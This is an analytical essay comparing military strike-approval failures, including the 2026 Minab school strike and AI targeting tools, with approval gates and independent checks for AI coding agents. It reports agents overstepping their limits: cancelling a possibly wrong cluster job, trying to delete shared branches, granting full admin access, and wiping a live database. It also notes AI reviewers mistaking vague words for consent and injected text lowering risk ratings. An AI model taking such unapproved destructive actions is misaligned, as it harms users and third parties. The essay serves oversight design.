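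Said found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's interpretation before a strike. In 2022 the Defense Department went further and adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with specialist staff at its headquarters and regional commands. Many of those positions had disappeared by the time US forces attacked Iran.

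### The school in Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. US forces were attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same block. In March, Barnes and colleagues reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data.

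The number of deaths is still uncertain, but it is probably between 150 and 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded in an assessment it last updated in October. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) in March gave at least 165 deaths, while Iranian officials said at least 175. Iranian state media later listed 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. There is less agreement about the number of children, and Bloomberg's count is much lower, at 123 or more.

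#### What the record contained

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images examined by the New York Times show that it was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. By 2018 the walls were blue and pink. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the school had a "years-long online presence," and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

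The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the military's target information, still labeled the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Reviewers who saw that label could treat the school as part of a legitimate target.

An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in an intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticized the system in 2020.

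Before the Belgrade strike, some officials knew where the embassy was but had never recorded it for targeting. The Minab analyst recorded the information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The job may well have looked finished to the analyst. A tool that accepts a correction without passing it on can be worse than one that refuses it, because an analyst who sees a refusal at least knows to try somewhere else.

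#### The checks before the strike

The base was a deliberate target, so a shortage of time on February 28 cannot explain why the record stayed wrong for years. Officers had several chances to correct it. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026), relying on press reports about the analyst, wrote that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. He asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns. Repeated validation would be expected if the folder never changed.

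Intelligence officers are also supposed to check old DIA data against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite photographs. The imagery behind the Minab target was reportedly seven years old. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported for the news site Semafor that reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with older ones. That is plausible for the walls and entrances, but a painted sports field should have made reviewers question the target even without older images.

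Part of the explanation may be that nobody was paying much attention to the base. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and the Iranian navy became a priority only once the war began. A target list compiled over decades will contain many entries that no specialist has examined recently. These may do no harm for years, until a war makes them all urgent at once.

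Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the software staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

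If this is accurate, commanders went ahead with the Minab strike despite a warning in the system, whereas reviewers of the Belgrade strike had no hint of a problem. The number of targets with the same warning matters, but it is not public. A warning on one target in 50 is a good reason to stop and check. If most of the list had the warning, it showed only that the records were generally old, and checking every one would have delayed the campaign. Even then, the commanders would have had reason to accept the delay, or to begin with the targets whose records were current.

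It is also unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting, a check by outside intelligence agencies that American doctrine lets the commander decide whether to order. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally also look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for a computer comparison of satellite images if they saw anything odd. He could not establish whether they had asked for one.

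#### Fewer people and more targets

By February 2026 the Pentagon had also dismantled much of the organization it had built after the Kabul strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. According to the investigation, the department had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

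It is hard to know whether a full team would have found the school. Ten people could not have examined the whole target list on the eve of the war, but they could have worked through parts of it in the preceding months. Someone whose job is to look for schools and clinics near a base is more likely to find one than someone whose job is to find parts of the base. The cut removed the reviewers with the most reason to check what surrounded the target in Minab.

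US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had reached 5,500 by March 11, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the first day's count was more than twice the daily average. Planners had chosen many of the targets long before, but officials told Bloomberg that staff had far less time to finalize them than in past conflicts.

The volume alone makes mistakes likely, even with good records. If *n* is the number of targets and *e* is the share with a fatal error in the record, the expected number of wrong strikes is:

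*expected wrong strikes = n × e*

If target records are 99.9% reliable, the expected number of mistaken strikes across 1,000 targets is one. A force that strikes ten targets a day could go for months without a mistake using equally reliable records. Commanders who judge a database by its performance in a small campaign will therefore be too confident when they begin a large one. The estimate of one mistaken strike assumes that nobody catches the errors beforehand, although later checks exist to catch them.

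#### Did AI contribute?

Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data to help staff choose and rank targets. Maven also contains large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. This led many people to suspect in March that an AI system had picked the school.

The first detailed reporting attributed the error to people. Officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. Albergotti went further, based on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. He wrote that the military then mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that analysts had listed in advance. He argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because software could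 have compared the satellite images or found the school on the internet.

Bloomberg's September report gave AI a larger role, citing officials involved in the inquiry who named overreliance on it as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. With Maven, work that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record. According to Erfan, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. The company has since added a function to Maven that looks for such flaws.

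These accounts are more compatible than they seem. In both accounts, people let the record go out of date, and neither account involves Maven inventing a target. They differ on why nobody caught the error in the last days before the strike. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, AI contributed to the accident without producing any false output. Palantir's answer is compatible with this too, since it amounts to saying that the check was never Maven's job.

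The stale record is the better established cause so far. It appears in nearly every account, and satellite images show the changes to the building. The claim about overreliance depends on what anonymous officials told reporters some staff expected. It would take the full investigation to show whether those staff were responsible for reviewing this target. Albergotti's account is also limited, because he wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the reports about the 2019 note and the database warnings, and his general description of what AI is used for does not establish what happened in Minab.

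Claude's role is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters for responsibility, but it may have mattered less in practice if officers had only minutes to consider each suggestion.

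Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI initiative Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. The military may therefore no longer have had enough analysts to go back to checking everything by hand, which used to take hours for each target folder.

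There is also little evidence that AI had made earlier strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased. The increase may have had other causes, and the study did not measure how often forces misidentified their targets, so it is weak evidence about Minab.

#### The delayed reviews

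American forces normally assess the result of a strike in three stages. They completed the first two within a week, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all available intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although his sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

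The Pentagon had announced a separate investigation in March, under a general from outside Central Command. A US official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but another of Cohen's sources said they could have. The official's argument has some merit, because the DIA supplied the faulty data and would partly have been examining its own work. But the agency's analysts knew the databases best, and a quick technical review could have found other outdated targets while the war continued.

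The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end," according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who spoke to CNN attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organization. Other sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, even though commanders still ordering strikes could have used it.

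Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to publish the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). There was still no sign of its release by early December.

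The secrecy also prevents outsiders, and most of the people who maintain target lists elsewhere in the US military, from determining which of the reported failures was decisive, more than nine months after Minab. By comparison, Central Command published its Kunduz findings within seven months, and Said presented his on Kabul in just over two.

### How common is misidentification?

Four famous accidents cannot show how often strikes go wrong in these ways. They became famous partly because the victims were identified and had employers or governments that could contradict the first official account. A strike on a farmer's house in a remote district may never be investigated.

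Researchers who have studied larger numbers of incidents usually separate two causes of civilian casualties. Either forces mistake civilians or civilian buildings for military targets, or they identify the target correctly but harm nearby civilians they did not notice or expect. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, treat both as major causes in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Collateral damage estimation helps mainly with the second, because an analyst who believes a school is a barracks will count the people inside as soldiers.

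Estimates of how common each cause is depend heavily on who investigates. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own reports on possible civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria for the New York Times. The military had cited misidentification in about 4% of cases. At the sites that Khan and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

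The sites were not a random sample, so 17% is not a reliable rate for the whole campaign. But the direction of the difference is easy to explain. An assessor whose only evidence is a video from above and a folder describing a house as an enemy base will tend to record the dead as enemies, while visitors to the site can ask neighbors about the people who lived in the house. The military's method is therefore worst at detecting mistakes caused by errors in its own information.

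RAND, a policy research institute, described related problems in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), a study that Congress had required. The military required more evidence to accept a report of civilian casualties as credible than its stated standard implied. RAND also concluded that the department lacked the organization, training and equipment to meet its responsibilities for civilian harm, and that commands preparing for large wars were especially unprepared. The study was published before the staff cuts and four years before the campaign in Iran.

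Neither study gives a dependable figure for the share of approved strikes that hit the wrong target, which would require knowing the truth about the strikes that nobody questioned. For the four described here, the failures are at least specific enough to set side by side:

| Check | Belgrade, 1999 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | An officer estimated the position from street addresses | The coordinates were correct | Analysts misread ordinary errands as preparation for an attack | The record still described a school as a military site |
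| Protection of civilian sites | The databases had the embassy's old address | The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list | A private car and home would not normally be on such a list | The military label hid the school from reviewers |
| Positive identification | The crew bombed the approved coordinates | The crew matched a spoken description to the wrong building | The crew followed one car throughout, but it was the wrong car | The missiles flew to coordinates based on old data |
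| Last review before the attack | Reviewers relied on the faulty databases | Headquarters received the hospital's coordinates but did not compare them with the list | The team missed a child visible on the video | Whether anyone asked for vetting or an image comparison is unknown |
| Doubts and warnings | An officer's calls did not reach senior managers | MSF's calls came after the firing had begun | The CIA's reported warning came seconds before impact | An analyst's note stayed in a separate tool, and commanders reportedly bypassed database alerts |

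## Which agent actions should wait for approval, and from whom?

American forces refer a strike to a higher level of command when they expect enough harm from it, and a company could apply the same principle to its AI agents. Harmless actions would need no approval, and the more damage an action could do, the more authority its approver would need. This is difficult to apply because agents deal with files, payments and messages, and the harm from these has no common measure like expected casualties.

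### Sorting actions by the harm they could do

Four properties of an action matter most: whether anyone can undo it, how large the loss could be, whether it affects third parties, and how certain the agent is that it is about to change the right file, account or machine.

Whether an action should wait for approval depends on both its size and how reversible it is. Permanently deleting an empty folder needs no approval, and a large change that one command would exactly undo can usually be reviewed afterwards.

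An agent's user can consent to only some of the losses it might cause. A developer can accept the risk of losing her own files, but she can't accept that risk for customers whose records are in a shared database. Approval should come from someone entitled to accept the loss, who is often not the user.

The easiest property to overlook is whether the agent is certain which object it is acting on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. If it did, any estimate of the loss would also be wrong, because it would be about a different job. The Joint Chiefs of Staff remark in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, though they give no figures.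 An agent that is unsure of its object should ask the user which one they mean before anyone considers approval. A specific question such as "Job 4471 or job 4417?" is also easier to answer well than "Allow this command?"

These examples show how the four properties might determine the approver:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Third parties | Is the object certain? | Suitable approver |
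|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program file that has a saved earlier version | Yes | Minutes of work | None | Yes | None |
| Delete a test folder | Only from a backup | Small, if it really is a test folder | None | Only after a check for links to other folders | An automatic reviewer |
| Cancel "my job" on a shared cluster | No, the job has to start again | Hours or weeks of computing | Perhaps a colleague | No | The user, after naming the job |
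| Pay a new supplier $200,000 | Only if the recipient cooperates | $200,000 | Perhaps the real supplier | Only after a check of the account details | A second person in the finance department |
| Delete a live customer database | Only from a separate backup | Possibly the whole business | The customers | Only after a check of the live system | The database's owner and a second engineer |

When a target has several aim points, US analysts normally give the whole target the rating of its worst aim point. The same rule suits agents, because a long command may contain one dangerous step among several harmless ones. Anthropic's automatic reviewer likewise treats joined commands as a single action.

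### When a gate is worth its cost

Approval takes time, so it should cost less than the damage it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. A gate that catches a share *d* of the wrong actions saves *d* × *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth having when:

*d × p × L > c*

Here *c* is the average cost per action of review, delay and false alarms.

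Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong (*p* = 0.001) and the gate catches 90% of wrong actions (*d* = 0.9). If the possible loss is $200,000, the gate saves an average of 0.9 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $180 per action, so it is worth spending up to that much on each review. That would pay for two engineers to spend half an hour each on the request. If the possible loss is $50, the average saving is only 4.5 cents, which is less than it costs to have someone read the prompt.

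A company can also use the rule to choose between approvers. Say a minute of a developer's attention costs $1.50, while an automatic review costs 2 cents, including the cost of occasional false alarms. With the same *p* and *d*, the automatic review pays for itself when the possible loss is above about $22, and the developer's review when it is above about $1,700. But if the developer reviews actions after the automatic review has stopped 90% of the mistakes, only about one action in 10,000 is still wrong, and the developer's minute pays for itself only when the possible loss is above about $17,000. That figure assumes the developer would catch 90% of the mistakes the automatic review missed, which is optimistic.

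The rule treats a 0.1% chance of losing $200,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $200. That is reasonable for a large company, but losing $200,000 might bankrupt a small one, which should therefore be willing to spend more than $180. *L* must also include losses to third parties, which the company running the agent may be tempted to leave out.

### How little anyone knows about *p* and *L*

Real figures for *p* are scarce. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took inside the company. An automatic reviewer examined 720 of them and denied seven. That is 0.07% of all the actions but about 1% of those reviewed, so the estimate changes more than tenfold depending on which total is used. Denials are also a poor measure of mistakes, since the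 reviewer may have denied some actions that were fine and approved others that were wrong.

*L* is even harder to estimate, because most mistaken deletions cost little and a few cost a great deal. If 999 mistaken deletions cost $100 each and one costs $1 million, the average loss is about $1,100, eleven times the typical loss. Anyone who estimates *L* from experience has probably never seen the expensive case.

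The two estimates also tend to be wrong at the same time. If an agent mistakes live files for a test folder, deleting them would be wrong, and the same confusion makes the possible loss look small. An approver who relies on the agent's description will underestimate the danger when a gate is most useful.

If *p* and *L* could each be ten times too high or too low, the $180 in the example could be anything from $1.80 to $18,000. The rule still settles the easy cases. Reading a public web page needs no approval, and deleting a live customer database needs it even if the estimated loss is ten times too high. In closer cases, the rule is useful mainly because it makes people write down their assumptions. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measure that lowers a collateral damage estimate. An agent requesting approval could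 similarly mention that the last confirmed backup is nine days old.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made using its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

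At that rate, a session of 500 calls would contain about four irreversible ones, which a user could realistically examine carefully. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls in a week of command-line sessions, which would mean 79 requests in a session of 500 calls.

The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so they treat their estimate of that involvement as an upper bound. They also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, whereas an agent that pays invoices may take irreversible actions routinely.

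The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have probably become more active since. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which action-taking tools rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months. Many of these actions are reversible, so irreversible ones may not have grown as fast.

Anthropic argues in the study that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would rather ensure that people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions. Its argument is still sound for actions that a user can reverse, but it is much weaker for irreversible ones.

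### The tiers in current products

Developers already sort agents' actions into tiers, though reversibility is only one of the things they consider.

Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without approval, as does anything the user's own rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also need no approval, because the user can review them later in version history. Everything else goes to a second AI model, which by default has more than twenty rules for what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands, network connections and file edits, including edits inside the project.

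Auto mode's middle tier is safe only if the version history contains the file. If an agent overwrites notes that the user never saved there, the user can't restore them from the history.

In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the AI reviewer would replace the user as the usual approver on individual and team plans. By late November, terminal sessions on every plan normally started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for such changes even in auto mode.

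OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls in Codex: a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. In the usual setting, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside its working folder, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. This limits how much the agent can damage, but it doesn't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, so a deletion inside the folder may need no approval. OpenAI partly compensates by recommending read-only access for folders without version control. Codex also always asks before using an outside tool for an operation the tool's maker has labeled destructive, which helps only if the maker labeled it correctly.

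The closest match to the military practice is guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, for payments, deletions and external messages than for ordinary changes. It takes into account the type of action, the resource affected and warning signs such as an unusual time of day. AWS also recommends that fixed rules determine the final risk level, because malicious text in a request could cause a language model to rate the request as low-risk.

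| System | No review | Review | Strictest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Tools that cannot change anything, and edits inside the project | A second AI model reviews everything else | The model is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders |
| AWS guidance | Reading | One person reviews low-risk changes | Payments, deletions and external messages may need several reviewers |
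| Codex in its usual setting | Work inside the folder | The user or an AI reviewer considers requests to go beyond it | The AI reviewer denies requests with critical risk |

Newer systems also treat uncertain cases separately. Kiro's new reviewer approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain ones to the user. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

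In the coding tools, the approver is normally the user or an AI model, no matter how much could be lost. Administrators can forbid some actions, but a junior developer with access to the live database might still be able to approve its deletion. A company that wants a more senior person to decide may have to enforce this outside the tool, for example by withholding the database password from the developer and the agent.

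### What an approval covers

Choosing the right approver doesn't help if the agent then does more than the person agreed to. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its AI reviewer had wrongly allowed, it found that the reviewer had usually recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

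An approval should therefore specify four things:

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) | Three branches, each listed by name |
| Action | "Clean up" | Delete |
| Scope | Not stated | Only the copies on the user's laptop, leaving those on the shared server |
| Expiry | Not stated | One attempt within ten minutes, and only if nobody has changed the branches |

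The vague version comes from an incident at Anthropic. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," and it tried to delete branches on the server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

Scope also includes the permissions an agent grants. In another case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, which would have met the request but given far more access than the person wanted. Auto mode blocked the action.

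Delegation between agents can also make a user's consent seem broader than it was. A main agent may give part of a task to a subagent, which receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be. Anyone reviewing only the subagent's work would then think the user had authorized everything in it. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for.

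Approvals need to expire because the facts behind them change. The Joint Chiefs call collateral damage estimates "perishable." Likewise, a backup that existed in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that when Codex's AI reviewer denies an action, the user can override the denial only for that exact action, for one retry and in the same context. The reviewer then considers the action again and may still refuse. Requests for approval should expire too. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends trying other reviewers, then blocking the action if they don't answer either.

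Standing permissions are convenient for routine work but easy to write too broadly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger. Auto mode ignores such rules. Trębacz and colleagues found a user whose settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approvals.

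AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a particular command, type of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. Riskier operations should need either approval every time or a permission that is renewed at set intervals. A rule that lets an agent run a program's standard tests is fairly safe, but one that lets it make any payment to any supplier is not.

### Harmless steps that add up

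One objection to approving actions one at a time is that several harmless steps can together have an irreversible result. Suppose a company has a database, a nightly backup and an older snapshot. An agent deletes the snapshot to save money, which is fine because the backup exists. Later it deletes the backup to free up space, which seems fine because the live database still works. It then makes a mistake while changing the live database, and there is no copy left to restore. An approval gate could catch the last step if it checked which copies still existed, but not if it relied on a fixed list that classified database changes as recoverable.

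Small losses can add up in the same way. With the earlier figures, a $50 payment justifies only 4.5 cents of checking, so nobody would review it. But 400 such payments to one wrong account would lose $20,000. The rule justifies $18 of checking for the whole batch. Reviewing each payment at $1.50 would cost $600, far above that limit, but a single $1.50 review of the batch would be well worth it. Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions misses such cases because the study looked at each tool call separately.

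One option is to have people approve plans as well as single actions. A plan shows how the steps fit together, and people seem more willing to reject a plan than a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Other Anthropic research found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This suggests that users have stronger views about plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they notice dangers.

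Plans also leave out the details that cause many accidents. For example, a user could approve a sensible plan to test repairs on copies of the files without learning that some of the folders lead back to the originals. Approving a plan can also remove later checks. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan can choose to review each edit or let auto mode take over. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, one of the choices approves the plan and turns off further prompts. Pressing Shift and Tab, which normally changes the permission mode, also approves the plan when these choices are on the screen.

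Plan approval therefore works better alongside approval of single actions. The plan could list its irreversible steps and limit the total money or number of files involved, and the agent would stop for approval before each of those steps. Military commanders do something similar when they approve a list of targets but still require the crew to identify each one before firing. If the agent reached a limit or had to change the plan, it would need new approval.

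## What makes a second check independent?

The Decoder reports that the US military reviewed the Minab school as a target several times, but that nobody updated the record that labeled it a military site. If every reviewer trusts the same wrong record, five reviews are no more likely to find the error than one.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 90% of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 1%.

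Now suppose that for half of all errors the two checkers depend on a common source, such as the same database, and therefore either both catch the error or both miss it. For those errors the second check adds nothing, and the pair misses 10%. For the other half the pair still misses 1%:

*missed by both = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%*

Out of 1,000 errors, the pair would miss 55 instead of 10, and 50 of the 55 would come from the common source.

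Adding more checkers with the same weakness hardly helps. A third checker lowers the share of errors missed from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of further checkers could bring it below 5%. Better checkers help more. If each missed 5% of errors instead of 10%, the pair would miss about 2.6%. But an organization could lower that to 1.9% by keeping the original checkers and reducing the shared fraction from a half to a tenth. The organization will rarely know this fraction in advance, because it only learns about errors that somebody eventually caught.

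### Data, reasoning, incentive and authority

Checkers can be independent in their data, reasoning, incentives and authority. Two checkers have independent *data* if they learn about the target or file from different sources, and independent *reasoning* if neither starts from the other's conclusion. A checker has independent *incentives* if saying no doesn't hurt them, and independent *authority* if they can stop the action without first persuading the person who proposed it.

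Unlike the rest, authority doesn't affect whether a checker notices an error. It matters because a checker who notices an error must also be able to stop the action.

| Independence of | A strike in which it was missing | What it requires for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Belgrade: reviewers relied on databases with the embassy's old address | The checker looks at the live system itself |
| Reasoning | Kabul: the team read ordinary errands as preparation for an attack | The checker does not start from the agent's explanation |
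| Incentive | Minab: no civilian-harm official reviewed the site | The checker loses nothing if the task takes longer |
| Authority | Belgrade: an officer with doubts had no formal way to hold the target | The harness waits until the checker allows the action |

A check can have independent information but no authority to stop an action, or the reverse. When an American commander orders target vetting, the national intelligence agencies may have sources that the targeting staff lack, and nobody judges them by the number of targets they supply. But their replies do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. When a coding tool asks its user for permission, the user has full authority to refuse but may know nothing about the command beyond what the agent has just told them.

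### Red teams

After the Kabul strike, Lieutenant General Said recommended giving someone the job of challenging the team's interpretation before a strike. The military calls this person or group a red team. Its members argue against the strike whether or not they believe it is wrong, which makes it easier for a junior officer to contradict a senior one.

A red team in Kabul could have asked, for each observation of the white Corolla, how often an innocent driver would do the same thing. In the invented example used earlier for that strike, the odds that the driver was an attacker started at 1 to 9. Three observations that each seemed five times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent driver raised the probability to 93%. Suppose the red team had persuaded the commander that two of the observations were only twice as likely for an attacker, and that the third, loading containers, was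 equally likely for an aid worker. The odds would then have been 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

The red team would have needed no new information to make that argument. That is a strength, but it also limits what a red team can catch, because it mainly provides independent reasoning. If its members had read only the Minab target folder, they would have had little basis for an objection, because the folder described a military site. To find the school, they would have needed permission and time to look beyond the folder.

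Larry Lewis of CNA supports the idea behind red teams. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged." Lewis warned that AI that only copies current military tasks could speed up this kind of error. He also thinks that checking the results afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without that check, a force cannot know how many errors its reviewers miss, or how many they miss for the same reason.

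A developer could set up a red team for an AI agent by instructing a second model to find the best reason not to run a command. But the second model will probably find a reason every time. Its objections are more useful if it has to back them with facts that can be checked, such as "this address is also in the public website's settings."

### How double-checks work in a hospital

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks than AI companies do. Many require two nurses to check a child's medicine before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, then compared what the observers recorded with the patients' medical records.

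The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed," meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and the order is for 15 milligrams of medicine per kilogram, or 180 milligrams. The liquid contains 24 milligrams per milliliter, so the correct dose is 7.5 milliliters. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and prepares about 13 milliliters. If she asks her colleague, "21 kilos, so 13 milliliters, right?", the colleague can check the arithmetic carefully and still approve nearly twice the correct dose.

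*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work directly from the original order and compare the result with the prepared medicine. She should look at the first nurse's check only after finishing her own. This would catch the misread weight, but not a mistake in the doctor's order, because both nurses rely on that order.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between required double-checks and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses. The study is evidence against primed checks, but it included only 36 independent ones, too few to show whether those work better.

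When the rule didn't require a second check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help. More careful nurses may also have asked for checks more often, in which case the checks may have done little to reduce errors.

A company can require two approvals for an agent's action, have records showing that everyone complied, and still get only one real check. An approver who receives the agent's message "I'm deleting the unused test database, OK?" has been told the answer before checking it, like the nurse who hears "13 milliliters, right?"

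### Checking the live system

In July 2026 a developer connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to the database behind a personal website. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault," from the agent's message) retells the developer's Reddit post about the incident.

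The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing databases, that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma uses a "shadow database," a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated instructions.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't mention them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

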